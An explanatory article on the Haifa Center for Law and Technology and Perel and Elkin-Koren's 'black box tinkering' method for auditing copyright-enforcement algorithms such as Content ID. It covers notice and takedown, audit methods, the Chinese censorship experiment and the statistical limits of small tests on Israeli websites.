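# The Haifa Center for Law and Technology and Black Box Tinkering as a Way to Audit Algorithms

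## The Haifa center and the rise of algorithmic copyright enforcement

Black box tinkering tests an automated system from outside. The tester gives a live system chosen inputs, records what it does with them, and uses the record to hold the system's operator to account. Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren, who both worked at the Haifa Center for Law and Technology in Israel, proposed the method in *Black Box Tinkering* (2017). They meant it as a check on algorithmic enforcement, the use of software to detect, block or remove content that appears to break the law or a platform's rules. (A platform is a website or service that hosts what its users upload; legal texts also call it an "online intermediary" or "online service provider".) Perel and Elkin-Koren doubted that the public could oversee such software by reading what its operators publish about it, and they tested their method on Israeli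 websites that host videos and images. They chose copyright as their test case, a field where automated enforcement started early and spread to all the major platforms.

### The center

The Haifa Center for Law and Technology describes itself as the first center in Israel to study the connection between law and technology. It is part of the University of Haifa's law faculty and runs research, conferences and a master's program, partly to give legislators a scientific basis for laws on new technology. Elkin-Koren founded it with Michael Birnhack, a scholar of privacy and intellectual property. She was its founding director from 2003 to 2019, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. In 2020 she became a professor at Tel Aviv University, where she directs a center for digital law and innovation.

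Daniel Benoliel, a law professor at Haifa, now runs the center. The center's *People* page lists him as the only director and Eldar Haber, who writes on cyber law and criminal law, as a faculty member, but the University of Haifa's profile of Haber calls him a co-director.

Much of the center's current work concerns AI. In 2025, Haber won a €2 million European Research Council grant to study generative AI in criminal justice. Research students are writing about deepfakes and digital replicas of people, accountable AI in the public sector, and trust in AI within the legal system. The center also teaches courses on algorithmic decision-making and the transparency of automated systems, and its students can work in a legal clinic that handles questions of privacy, AI and civil liberties.

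### Notice and takedown

Algorithmic copyright enforcement grew out of notice and takedown, a procedure that its drafters designed around letters between people. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, shields a platform from liability for its users' infringements if it meets certain conditions. Notice and takedown is the best known of these conditions.

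Tang (2023) describes the sequence in *Privatizing Copyright*. A copyright owner who finds an infringing upload sends the platform a notice stating a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorized the use. The platform must then remove the material promptly or risk losing its protection. The uploader may respond with a counter-notice arguing that the removal was a mistake. The counter-notice must include the uploader's name and address and consent to a court's jurisdiction, so an anonymous uploader must give up anonymity to send one. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the complainant goes to court first.

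Nobody judges the complaint before the material comes down. A platform that removes a lawful video loses very little, but one that ignores a valid notice may be sued, so the sensible policy for most platforms is to comply. However, in *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that a copyright holder must consider fair use before sending a notice. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting and teaching. In practice, though, Tang writes, relying on research by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, that rightsholders seldom consider fair use, platforms largely acquiesce, and users rarely send counter-notices.

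YouTube screens counter-notices before passing them on. For removals requested in the second half of 2023, it forwarded 21.4% of them and rejected 75.8%. The rejected ones lacked details required by law or failed to explain the uploader's right to the material. Uploaders commonly mistake crediting the owner for having permission. Many of these rejections were probably correct, but counter-notices are a poor safeguard against mistaken removals when three quarters of them are filled in wrongly.

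Rightsholders then began using bots to search for infringing copies and send notices in bulk, and the volume soon exceeded what human staff could read. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright disputes, reports in *A DMCA "Bot War"* that Google Search processed 250,000 takedown notices in a year about fifteen years ago and more than five billion removal requests in 2025. Many of the addresses in those requests were not in Google's index. Large platforms responded to the automated notices with their own software.

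Israel has no statute equivalent to section 512, but its courts developed a similar notice-and-takedown rule through case law, modeled on the American act. Israeli platforms therefore follow the procedure without a statutory form for the notice, a fixed deadline, or a statutory right for the uploader to file a counter-notice. In *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement*, Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018) studied how the procedure operates in practice. They found that platforms had removed some material on questionable grounds, and concluded that the procedure is open to misuse where legal oversight is thin. Such a study is possible because each notice is a document that identifies a complainant, a work and a location, so a researcher who obtains it can examine whether the complaint was sound.

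### Upload filters and Content ID

An upload filter checks content when a user uploads it, before anyone has complained, so it leaves no such document. The best-known example is Content ID, which YouTube launched in 2007. That same year, the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over infringing clips.

According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the system compares uploads with a database of reference files, which are audio and video files that copyright owners supply. The software reduces each reference file to a fingerprint, a compact set of numbers that captures features of the sound or picture and changes little when someone compresses the file or cuts a piece out of it. When a user uploads a video, the software fingerprints it in the same way and searches the database for passages that match closely enough. A match produces a claim, and YouTube then takes the action the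 rightsholder chose beforehand: it blocks the video, runs advertisements on it for the rightsholder's benefit, or only reports its viewing figures. The action can differ by country. To use the system, an applicant must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people often upload.

A match shows that two files share a passage, but not whether the use is lawful. Suppose a comedian uploads a two-minute parody of a pop song and includes six seconds of the original recording so that the audience recognizes the target. The software correctly detects the six seconds. A US court would also consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the song, how much of it the parody took, and the parody's effect on the market for the original. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody can be fair use. A fingerprint bears on only one of these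 four factors, the amount taken. There is no set number of seconds below which copying is legally safe, but whoever configures a filter has to choose one.

If the filter blocks the parody and a court would have allowed it, the block is a false positive, which means that lawful content is removed or blocked as if it were infringing. Better fingerprints would not prevent this, because the fingerprint was accurate. Burk's *Algorithmic Fair Use* argues that automating such a legal standard raises practical and technical problems, and that the software's limits will shape what users expect the law to permit. Frosio's *Algorithmic Enclosure* counts the blocking of lawful uses that depend on context among the main design failures of filtering. He would let platforms keep automation but limit preventive blocking to manifest infringements.

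False positives also arise when a reference file is invalid. A news channel once supplied reference footage that included NASA's public-domain pictures of a Mars rover. Content ID then generated claims against other channels that had used the pictures, including NASA's own. YouTube describes the episode in its transparency report and acknowledges that one invalid reference file can affect thousands of videos, whereas a wrongful notice usually affects only one or a handful.

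An uploader who objects to a claim must first take the objection to the claimant, rather than to YouTube or a judge. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant then has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it, demand the removal of the video, or do nothing and let the claim lapse. If the claimant reinstates it, an eligible uploader can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to give up the claim or file a formal removal request. The statutory procedure, which includes a counter-notice and a route to court, begins only after a formal removal request. Until then, YouTube's own rules and its contracts with rightsholders govern the dispute. Tang shows that these contracts are confidential and that, on the largest platforms, they have mostly displaced section 512. From court filings, news reports and a leaked agreement, Tang also concludes that they remove fair use protection.

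YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its transparency report, which TorrentFreak summarized in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. These claims came from 4,454 rightsholders and made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51%. They won 67.42% of those disputes, and those who lost and appealed won three times out of four. Only 10,698 claims reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

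YouTube may be right to take figures like these as a sign that its system works well, with few disputes and "real recourse" for people who bring them, but the figures are also compatible with a much worse record. In more than 90% of cases the rightsholder chose to leave the video up and earn money from it, and an uploader who was making nothing from the video has little reason to object. Objecting also carries some risk, because a claimant who responds with a valid removal request can put a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. The success rate of disputes doesn't measure error either, since a claimant who fails to reply within 30 days loses even if the claim was sound. Almost 2.5 billion claims were never disputed, and if one in a hundred of those were wrong, there would be about 25 million mistaken claims a year that the published figures don't reveal.

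### From "Challenging the Black Box" to the Stanford article

Engineers call a system a black box when an observer can see its inputs and outputs but not how it works. Content ID fits this description fairly well. An uploader knows which video they uploaded and whether it received a claim, but not what length or closeness of match produced the claim.

Elkin-Koren had been lecturing on related topics for years before the 2017 article, including "Enforcement by Platforms" in Berlin in 2008 and "Automated Enforcement" in Haifa in 2009. In June 2015 she asked an Oxford audience whether algorithms are "trustworthy law enforcers", using copyright as the example. The center made the subject a research project, *Challenging The Black Box*. According to the project description, the public does not know what platforms remove, who decides and how, or how anyone might influence the decision. The description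 adds that an unaccountable gatekeeper could also abuse its position to shut out competitors.

The project set out to map the obstacles to public scrutiny. The algorithms are complex, and many of them learn, so an account of how a filter behaved last year may no longer be accurate. Counter-notices had failed as a check. The researchers also meant to examine possible remedies, including Google's voluntary transparency reports and a legal duty to disclose. The project description already mentions "black box tinkering" in a minor role, as a useful practice whose legal prohibition is one of the obstacles. Perel and Elkin-Koren used the phrase in the same way in an abstract with almost the same title.

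Perel and Elkin-Koren made the full argument in *Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* (2016), published in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*. They argue that when a platform's software detects suspected infringements, rules on them and removes the material, a private company that seeks profit and may be biased acts as both police and court. Legal systems normally separate those roles and hold each accountable. They define accountability as requiring decision makers to justify their choices, answer for their actions, and bear responsibility for failures and wrongdoing. They then assess the transparency, due process and public oversight of algorithmic enforcement, and conclude that platforms lack sufficient measures to secure accountability.

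Platforms have their strongest defense on due process. YouTube notifies uploaders of claims and lets them dispute and appeal, and in 2025 about two thirds of disputes ended with the claimant releasing the claim or letting it lapse. But due process protects individuals case by case. It depends on the person affected noticing the error, caring about it and knowing enough to object, and it does not reveal patterns across a million cases. Finding those patterns is a task for public oversight, which faces the same obstacles as the Haifa project. The article groups these obstacles as technical, legal and practical, and its legal obstacles include rules that keep people from learning how the algorithms around them behave.

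Perel and Elkin-Koren considered several ways to increase public scrutiny, and greater transparency was a prominent one. Their research was already becoming more practical. In November 2015 Elkin-Koren spoke at a conference on empirical copyright research under the title "Uncovering the Invisible: Studying Algorithmic Online Enforcement", and in October 2016 she gave a talk in Berlin called "Tinkering". They had to work out how the public could check a filter without access to its inner workings. The operator holds the code, the thresholds and the records of what the filter blocked, while an ordinary user sees only what happened to his or her own uploads.

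## What black box tinkering means and why its authors preferred it to disclosure

Users who see only their own uploads can still test a platform's filter by choosing what to upload. Suppose someone films a street, makes two copies of the video, adds a hit song to one and posts both. If the platform blocks the copy with the song and accepts the other, the song almost certainly triggered the block. Perel and Elkin-Koren built their method on comparisons like this, which let users learn something about a filter without seeing its code.

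### The definition and its sources

Black box tinkering means testing a live system, one that the public uses, with chosen inputs and recording its responses in order to hold the operator to account. *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's online catalog of copyright research, describes the method as experiments on live platforms under conditions that the researcher controls.

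The word "tinkering" comes from Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist whom Perel and Elkin-Koren cite. In 2002 Felten started a blog called Freedom to Tinker, a name defined in its masthead as "your freedom to understand, discuss, repair, and modify the technological devices you own". He thought the law was turning against this freedom. In a 2013 post he blamed a "permission culture" that punishes people for acting without authorization, even if they do no damage.

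Felten's definition covers devices that people own, but a filter belongs to the platform. Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a broader account with eight dimensions in *Freedom to Tinker* (2016). Under her account, people may investigate things in which they have "a property or other legitimate interest", learn by testing them, and tell others the results. People whose videos pass through a filter arguably have a legitimate interest in how it works, although Samuelson emphasizes investigations on one's own premises. Her list also includes repairing things and making new ones, which black box tinkering leaves out because an uploader can study a platform's filter but cannot fix it.

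Journalists were already doing something similar. Diakopoulos (2013), in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, observed that an investigator can piece together a theory of how a black box algorithm works by varying its inputs enough and watching the outputs. Diakopoulos called this reverse engineering and tried it on Google's and Bing's search suggestions. He entered 110 sex-related words and treated a word as blocked if it produced no suggestions. He then put "child" in front of the words and found that some of the suggestions led to child sexual abuse material, which the companies should have blocked.

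Two of his other examples show the value of testing a live system and controlling its inputs. Michael Keller, then at *The Daily Beast*, wanted to know which sensitive words the iPhone's spelling correction would not fix. He first queried a programming interface, but actual iPhones corrected some words that the interface had not. To see what users saw, he had to simulate iPhones and a person typing and clicking on them.

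ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, studied emails from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which sent different versions of the same message to different people. Readers forwarded thousands of these emails and answered a survey about themselves. ProPublica inferred that the campaign had targeted one message by age, but the campaign had actually used donation history, which correlated with age. To avoid this mistake, ProPublica needed to compare recipients of different ages with the same donation history. It did not control the campaign's data on recipients, and collecting more of the same emails would not have solved the problem.

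### Other ways to audit an algorithm

An algorithm audit is any systematic examination of an algorithm's behavior for errors or harm, from inside or outside. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines* (2025) reviews the available methods in light of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on platforms. The most common methods differ in what the investigator examines and who chooses the inputs.

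| Method | What the investigator examines | Who chooses the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | The program's instructions | Nobody, since the program need not run |
| Studying published removal data | The operator's own counts and records | Users |
| Scraping | Public pages, which software copies in bulk | Users |
| Sock-puppet audit | What a platform shows to fake accounts | The investigator |
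| Audit by ordinary users | What users notice and report | Users, sometimes in coordination |
| Black box tinkering | A live system's responses to test material | The investigator |

Scraping works badly on upload filters. A video that a filter blocks never appears on a public page, so no scraper can collect it.

Sock-puppet audits overlap with tinkering. Diakopoulos recounts that in 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* visited shopping sites from different places and with different invented browsing histories, and found that several sites varied their prices. At Staples, an office supply chain, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90% of the pricing pattern. The newspaper controlled the inputs and published what it found, so its investigation meets the definition of tinkering. Someone testing a filter usually keeps the accounts alike instead and changes what they post.

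Audits by ordinary users often start when somebody happens to notice an odd result and others look for more. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) studies how such groups work together, and Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, considers how their work could shape oversight policy. These audits become tinkering once the users design their own inputs. In 2020, Twitter users posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which face the site's automatic cropping would keep.

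A user whose video is removed starts tinkering when they upload it again without its soundtrack and note what happens. Just complaining about the removal is not tinkering, because even if the complaint is justified, a single removal doesn't show which feature of the video caused it.

Viacom sought disclosure rather than tinkering in its lawsuit against YouTube. It asked the court to make YouTube hand over source code, which would have given it inside access without any testing, and the court refused. The judge observed in 2008 that Viacom could learn how YouTube's matching program worked by using it and watching it operate, which comes close to recommending tinkering.

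The definition also applies outside copyright. A researcher might send a public chatbot two requests for career advice that differ only in the user's name, and repeat each one many times because the answers may vary. This is tinkering if the researcher uses the comparison to hold the developer accountable for any difference. The chatbot is giving advice rather than policing content, so this doesn't test algorithmic enforcement, but the method is the same.

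### The experiment on Chinese censorship

Perel and Elkin-Koren took one of their models from political science. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) investigated two theories about what Chinese censors remove from social media. The first is that they remove criticism of the state, and the second is that they remove posts about offline gatherings, such as protests, even when the posts support the government.

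An earlier study of more than 11 million posts had favored the second theory, but it could include only posts that had appeared online. Many Chinese sites hold some posts for review before publication, and posts that censors reject at that stage leave no public trace. The researchers therefore could not know whether the missing posts would have changed the result.

King and his colleagues opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including China's three largest microblogging services, and submitted 1,200 posts of their own in three rounds between April and July 2013. Native Chinese speakers wrote every post by hand, modeling them on real ones. Some posts concerned events such as a village protest over land for a golf course, while others concerned government policies and scandals that had not led to street protests. On both kinds of topic, they wrote posts for and against the government.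 The researchers kept the posts similar in length, used the same keywords in the posts they compared, and had the same assistants write all four types. They then assigned the posts to accounts at random and checked from computers inside and outside China which ones survived.

Writing about a protest or similar event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether the post praised or criticized the government made almost no difference. These results support the second theory. Because the researchers had randomized the posts, they didn't have to assume that censored and uncensored authors were otherwise alike.

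The experiment also exposed the automated stage of censorship. Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for review. They held 40% of everything the team submitted, and 63% of the held posts never appeared, so about a quarter of all the posts were never online to be scraped. The software was poor at finding what the censors wanted to block. It seemed to match keywords, and if anything it held slightly more posts that favored the government. Human censors later corrected its mistakes, so a site's keyword list alone would have been a poor guide to what the site finally censored.

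In part of the study, the team went beyond tinkering by setting up its own social media site in China, installing commercial censorship software, and asking the supplier's support staff how to use it. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Running its own site gave the team inside access to the software, which people who test somebody else's platform normally lack.

The experiment is also an awkward model in one respect, because Perel and Elkin-Koren used its technique for a political purpose, while King and colleagues had no plan to call the censors to account. King and colleagues wrote that they tried not to disturb the system they were studying, which they thought proper for scientists as distinct from advocates.

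### The argument against relying on disclosure

Perel and Elkin-Koren begin their case for tinkering with the effects of enforcement algorithms on the public. A filter that blocks a parody or a news clip limits what one person can say and what everyone else can see. They conclude that the public should take an active part in checking such systems. Their more contentious claim, according to the abstract reproduced by Copyright Evidence, is that proper accountability is "impossible" through passive observation of published disclosures. They give four reasons.

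Disclosure already produces more information than people can use. The article cites the terms that customers of services such as iTunes accept by clicking "I agree", usually without reading them. Automated enforcement makes the problem worse, since a full record of YouTube's copyright claims for 2025 would contain about 2.5 billion entries.

Code is hard to read even when it is disclosed. Few members of the public could find the numerical thresholds that a large program uses in place of legal concepts such as originality, substantial similarity and fair use. Those who could would still have to work out which lawful videos the thresholds would flag as infringing.

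Many systems also learn from data, so their behavior depends on the examples they have seen as well as on their code. Publishing the code would explain only part of what such a system does, and the explanation could go out of date as new data came in.

Finally, most enforcement algorithms belong to private companies, which have few duties to disclose anything. A US federal agency must generally publish a proposal and invite comments before adopting a rule, but a platform can change its filter without telling anyone. Courts may also protect the platform's secrets, as the source-code ruling in Viacom's case shows.

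Together these points make a good case against relying on disclosure alone, but "impossible" is too strong. The difficulties with code and learning systems do not affect simpler disclosures, such as counts of removals. Legislators could also impose more disclosure duties. And disclosure can work well if it is designed for its readers. Diakopoulos, who has his own doubts about transparency, notes that restaurant inspection scores and car safety ratings have been quite effective, whereas nutrition labels have had little effect on obesity. A platform could perhaps publish a figure as simple as a restaurant score, such as the share of lawful videos that its filter blocks.

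However, a restaurant score is useful because an inspector has visited the kitchen. To score a filter in a comparable way, someone would have to feed it videos known to be lawful and count how many it blocks, which is what a tinkerer does. Without an independent check, readers have to trust the operator. US law requires federal agencies to report on their data mining, and in 2012 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that it had done none during the period covered. Diakopoulos points out that documents Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency gave a different picture of the government's data mining. The case for better disclosure therefore weakens the claim that disclosure must fail, but not the case for testing.

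### What testing adds, and whether it helps people cheat

Testing avoids several of these problems because it examines what the system does. A tester doesn't need to read the code or wait for the operator's permission to see it, and can repeat the test if the system changes. The results are also easy to understand, such as a platform blocking one clip and accepting another.

Later scholarship has also questioned opening the black box. *Towards platform observability* criticizes regulators' preference for this approach, on the ground that the algorithms that match users with content do not follow the logic of traditional decision-making. Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, applies the idea of observability to the Digital Services Act. Observability means being able to watch what a platform does over time, including its effects on users. The criticism of opening the black box applies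 much more to plans to publish source code than to tinkering, which ignores the code. But it also points to a limit of tinkering, which shows only how a filter treats the tester's clips. Finding out what happened to millions of real uploads still requires data from the platform.

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) criticizes the phrase "black box", quoting the 2017 article as an example of a metaphor that presents algorithms as self-contained objects, independent of human perception and intervention. Copyright filters do depend on people, since rightsholders supply the reference files and decide whether a match leads to a block. Tinkerers can accept this criticism and still test filters from outside, because the tests record the combined result of software, staff and rightsholders, which is the result that affects the uploader. However, the tester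 may be unable to tell which of them was responsible.

Tinkering is more vulnerable to the worry about gaming, which is that people who learn a system's criteria will use them to evade it. People usually raise this objection against disclosure, but publishing a test's results can reveal criteria too. If a tester announced exactly how much a song had to be sped up for a filter to miss it, people could use that information to upload pirated music.

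Cofone and Strandburg (2026) offer a partial answer by proposing a test for when the operator of a decision-making system should have to disclose information despite concerns about gaming or trade secrets. They treat the operator as an agent who is supposed to serve society but has interests of its own, and who may cite these concerns to hide choices that benefit itself. They look for signs of self-interest in the kinds of errors the system makes and in how its decisions are distributed across groups.

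Their proposal is about disclosure, but tinkerers can use the same distinction between errors and criteria. A report that a filter blocked 30 of 100 lawful parodies would embarrass the platform but barely help a pirate. Testers could privately tell the platform the exact speed at which the filter stops recognizing a song. Secrecy offers limited protection, because a pirate can run the same experiments and has no reason to publish them. Testers should therefore be careful about what they publish, but the gaming objection is a weak reason to stop them from testing.

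### The public as testers

Perel and Elkin-Koren also valued tinkering because it gives the public an active role. People who test an algorithm choose the question themselves instead of relying on what the company decides to disclose in a transparency report. Perel and Elkin-Koren wanted the public to have a "meaningful and active interaction" with the algorithms that regulate its behavior, and they hoped the method would encourage social activism.

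This is the weakest part of their argument. Uploading two clips is easy, but the experiments that produced the best evidence took a lot of work. King and his colleagues had a large team, and some of the sites they tested accepted only users in a particular part of China. The *Wall Street Journal* had to rent servers in many places to compare prices. In practice, academics and reporters have often done the testing on the public's behalf, although the Twitter users who tested photo cropping show that amateurs can sometimes do it themselves.

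Public scrutiny may also weaken official oversight. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) argues that publishing a system's operating criteria moves enforcement from regulators to people who are not accountable for the outcome. It recommends stronger official audits instead, with independent auditors who can inspect proprietary models, mandatory reports of harmful outcomes, and legal ways for affected people to challenge decisions.

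The article criticizes disclosure, but its concern about accountability also applies to tinkerers. Nobody appoints them, and they choose what to test. A tester might work for a competitor of the platform or hold a grudge against it, and a careless test could damage an innocent company's reputation.

Testers can manage some of this risk by publishing their methods and materials so that others can repeat the test. The fear of displacing regulators is also weaker where there is little regulation, as with Content ID, which no US agency inspects. Where a regulator does exist, a well-documented test can give it a reason to investigate and some idea of where to look. But a tinkerer cannot order a platform to restore a video or change its filter, so someone with that power still has to act on the results.

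## The experiment on Israeli websites and what outside tests can prove

Perel and Elkin-Koren tested each stage of copyright enforcement, from upload to removal, with only a handful of images and videos. Their experiment is therefore a useful case for considering how much a test establishes, which anyone asked to act on the results needs to know.

### How the experiment worked

The experiment was part of a wider study of copyright enforcement in Israel. According to *The New Frontiers Of User Rights* (Elkin-Koren, 2016), the researchers chose the file-sharing websites named as the most popular on Israeli online forums, and confirmed the choice with the country's second-largest advertising company.

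The researchers prepared three images. One was an infringing copy of a known work and carried a copyright notice (the © symbol). The other two were lawful, but one also carried the notice. If a website blocked the lawful image with the notice but not the one without it, the notice probably triggered the block.

The researchers also prepared six videos. Two were similar infringing clips from the same protected video. One came from the original, which a system like Content ID could recognize, and the other from a copy that such a system might miss. A website that blocked only the first was probably matching files against a database. Another video set lawful photographs to an infringing song. Copyright Evidence describes a control for the music, which had the same footage without the song.

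The remaining three videos were lawful. Two were short clips, one with a copyright notice and one without. The last was a home video of a toddler singing 48 seconds of a copyrighted song, which the researchers considered clearly fair use. It resembles the video in the *Lenz* case, which showed two toddlers dancing to a Prince song in the family kitchen.

The researchers tried to upload each item and treated a failed upload as a sign of filtering. They checked periodically whether the items that uploaded successfully were still online. After 72 hours, they sent the website a notice alleging infringement, even if the item was lawful. They recorded how the website responded, how long it took, and whether it told the uploader about a removal. They noted whether the message gave a reason, named the complainant, or offered a way to object. Two weeks later, they tried to upload the removed items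 again to see whether the website would block them.

Copyright Evidence dates the data to 2013. Elkin-Koren doesn't date the experiment, but the lawsuits and Google takedown notices in the wider study also run to the end of 2013. The results therefore describe websites as they were more than a decade ago.

### The results

Elkin-Koren and Copyright Evidence report these results:

| What the websites did | Video websites | Image websites |
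|---|---|---|
| Apparently filtered content at upload | 25% | About 10% |
| Removed infringing content after a notice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Removed lawful content after a notice | 25% (the toddler video) | One third |
| Told the uploader about a removal | All | 11% |

Israeli law didn't require the filtering. Other websites left infringing material online even after a notice. Perel told a 2017 conference that the websites had removed both lawful and infringing content without any specific standard, according to IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law.

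Image websites seem to have removed lawful images more readily than infringing ones. The design may partly explain this, because each website received two lawful images and only one infringing image, so it had two chances to wrongly remove a lawful one. The difference may also be due to chance, since the sample was small.

### What a few websites can show

The percentages are published without the number of websites behind them, but the image figures look like they come from very small counts. The figures of 10%, 11% and 12.5% match one website in ten, one in nine and one in eight, so each may rest on a single website.

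If 12.5% does mean one website in eight, the 95% confidence interval for the removal rate among image websites in general runs from 0.3% to 53%. At a true rate of 0.3%, a researcher testing eight websites would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more removals. At 53%, the chance of seeing one removal or none would also be only 2.5%. The experiment would therefore be compatible with anything from almost no image websites removing such an image to about half of them doing so.

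The contrast between video and image websites is also weaker than it looks. If the researchers tested eight of each, four video websites and one image website removed the infringing material. With five removals among sixteen websites, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 28% of the time even if both types were equally likely to remove the material.

These calculations treat the websites as a random sample, but the researchers deliberately picked popular ones. If they tested nearly all the popular websites in Israel, the percentages describe that group directly, and the interval matters only for conclusions about other websites. Even then, each website received only a few items and might have treated a different image or song differently.

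If a website's operator says that it removes only infringing content, the removal of a single lawful video shows that the statement is false. But it doesn't show whether the website wrongly removes one lawful video in three or one in a million.

A test that finds no errors proves even less unless it is large. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of lawful uploads, ten lawful test clips will all get through about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, a tester needs 299 clips, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If the error affects one upload in a thousand, the tester needs 2,995.

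The tests must also be independent. Uploading the same clip 299 times to a filter that always returns the same result for it amounts to one test. The tester needs 299 different lawful clips, chosen at random from the kind of uploads the error rate is supposed to describe. A tester could find errors faster by uploading difficult cases, such as parodies with long musical quotations, but couldn't use the failure rate on those clips to estimate the rate for ordinary videos.

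Testers also need to know which clips are lawful. Fair use makes this difficult, because a rightsholder could dispute the researchers' view of the toddler video, and no court had ruled on it. Two earlier experiments avoided the problem by using old books. Erickson and Kretschmer (2019) describe both in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, a review of twenty years of research on notice and takedown.

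In one experiment, Christian Ahlert and colleagues posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American internet provider. They then complained on behalf of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British provider blocked the page immediately. The American provider asked for a statement that the complaint was accurate and made in good faith, and the researchers stopped there.

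In the other test, Sjoera Nas posted an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Eduard Douwes Dekker with ten Dutch providers and sent them similar complaints. Seven removed or blocked it, two ignored the complaint, and one correctly replied that the text was in the public domain. With only ten providers, the 95% confidence interval for the removal rate runs from 35% to 93%. Erickson and Kretschmer add that a provider's staff may not recognize even a well-known old literary text. The legal answer was certain, but the complaints were less typical of those that providers usually receive.

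### Whether software or a person decided

Perel and Elkin-Koren wanted to examine algorithmic enforcement, but an outside observer can't tell from a removal whether software or an employee made the decision. Their strongest evidence of automation comes from the upload stage. If a website instantly refuses only the version of a clip with the song, software is the likely explanation. The researchers treated a failed upload as filtering, which is less reliable without such a comparison because an upload can also fail when a file is too large or a server is faulty. A delay before publication would leave time for human review, which King and his colleagues found on many Chinese sites.

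Removal after a notice is harder to interpret. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed 29 online service providers and found that they handled notices very differently. Some received few notices and had staff read them. Others received more than 10,000 a year and processed them with software, and some also filtered uploads or gave rightsholders tools to remove material directly. A small Israeli website that took down the toddler video could have belonged to any of these groups.

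A removal within seconds at three in the morning points to software, but one that takes two days could come from a busy employee or from a program that runs in batches. The second upload provides better evidence. If a website accepted a clip at first, removed it after a notice and then blocked the same file instantly when it was uploaded again two weeks later, it had probably stored a fingerprint of the file. A tester could then upload a slightly altered copy to find out whether the software recognizes the content or only the exact file.

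Platforms sometimes disclose whether a removal was automated. YouTube used to show one message in place of videos that Content ID had blocked and another in place of videos it had removed after a manual request. Sabine Jacques and colleagues used these messages to study 1,839 music parodies. According to Erickson and Kretschmer, the group attributed 32.1% of the takedowns it measured in 2016 to the automated system and 6.4% to manual requests. The group could do this without uploading anything only because YouTube chose to show different messages.

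The uploader loses the video whether a person or a program made the mistake, so a tester can hold the website responsible without knowing which it was. But correcting the mistake requires knowing the cause, because new instructions to staff will not help if a fingerprint match caused the removal.

### What records of real takedowns add

Perel and Elkin-Koren sent the false notices themselves, so their results show how websites respond to false notices but not how often other people send them. The amount of lawful content removed depends on both. If a quarter of websites remove a lawful home video on request, 100 false notices spread evenly among them would lead to about 25 removals, and 10,000 would lead to about 2,500. To find out how many false notices people send, researchers have to examine records of real notices.

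Those records show how heavily copyright owners rely on the procedure. Elkin-Koren counted 7,091 requests to Google to remove Israeli webpages from its search results between July 2011 and December 2013. From 2010 through 2013, copyright owners filed 687 infringement lawsuits in Israel, and only 40% of them concerned the internet.

Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren examined such requests in more detail. About 10% of the removals were questionable, and some 5% of the sample probably concerned lawful material, according to Copyright Evidence's *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*. The figure is much higher in IPKat's report of a talk by Bar-Ziv, according to which 66% of copyright complaints really concerned matters such as parodies and bad reviews. The two sources are hard to reconcile unless they describe different sets of complaints.

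The same study also found the opposite failure. In 85% of cases, the infringing material was still on the original webpage after Google had removed the link. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by infojustice, multinational companies preferred to send notices to global intermediaries rather than to the local websites that hosted the material. Perel and Elkin-Koren's experiment could not have revealed this, because the researchers complained directly to the hosts.

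Urban, Karaganis and Schofield also studied a sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them sent to Google Search. About 4% of the requests targeted material that didn't match the work the sender claimed to own, and more than a quarter were questionable in some way. The larger figure is not an error rate, because a questionable request may still be valid.

Statistics drawn from records of notices can also mislead, because a few senders produce most of the notices. One entity sent 65% of the notices in Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren's sample, and private individuals sent only 1%. A change in one company's software could therefore alter the error rate for a whole country. Daniel Seng, who analyzed about 500,000 notices containing 57 million requests, found three cases in which the sender had named an employee as the copyright owner. Software repeated these three mistakes in 380,379 requests,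 and Google complied with more than 90% of those requests. The material may well have infringed someone's copyright anyway, but hundreds of thousands of faulty requests can come from very few independent mistakes.

Seng could not examine the removed material itself, and filtered uploads leave no notices to study, so experiments are better suited to those cases. Erickson and Kretschmer note that none of the studies they reviewed obtained data with a private company's cooperation, apart from notices that companies had given to a public database. They conclude that the potential for abuse is real but probably overstated, since rightsholders mostly pursue straightforward piracy and tolerate much of what users do with their works. This is a reasonable reading of the notices, but it is less reassuring about what would happen if someone decided to send false ones, because some Israeli and Dutch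 companies complied readily.

### The dispute over access to AI models

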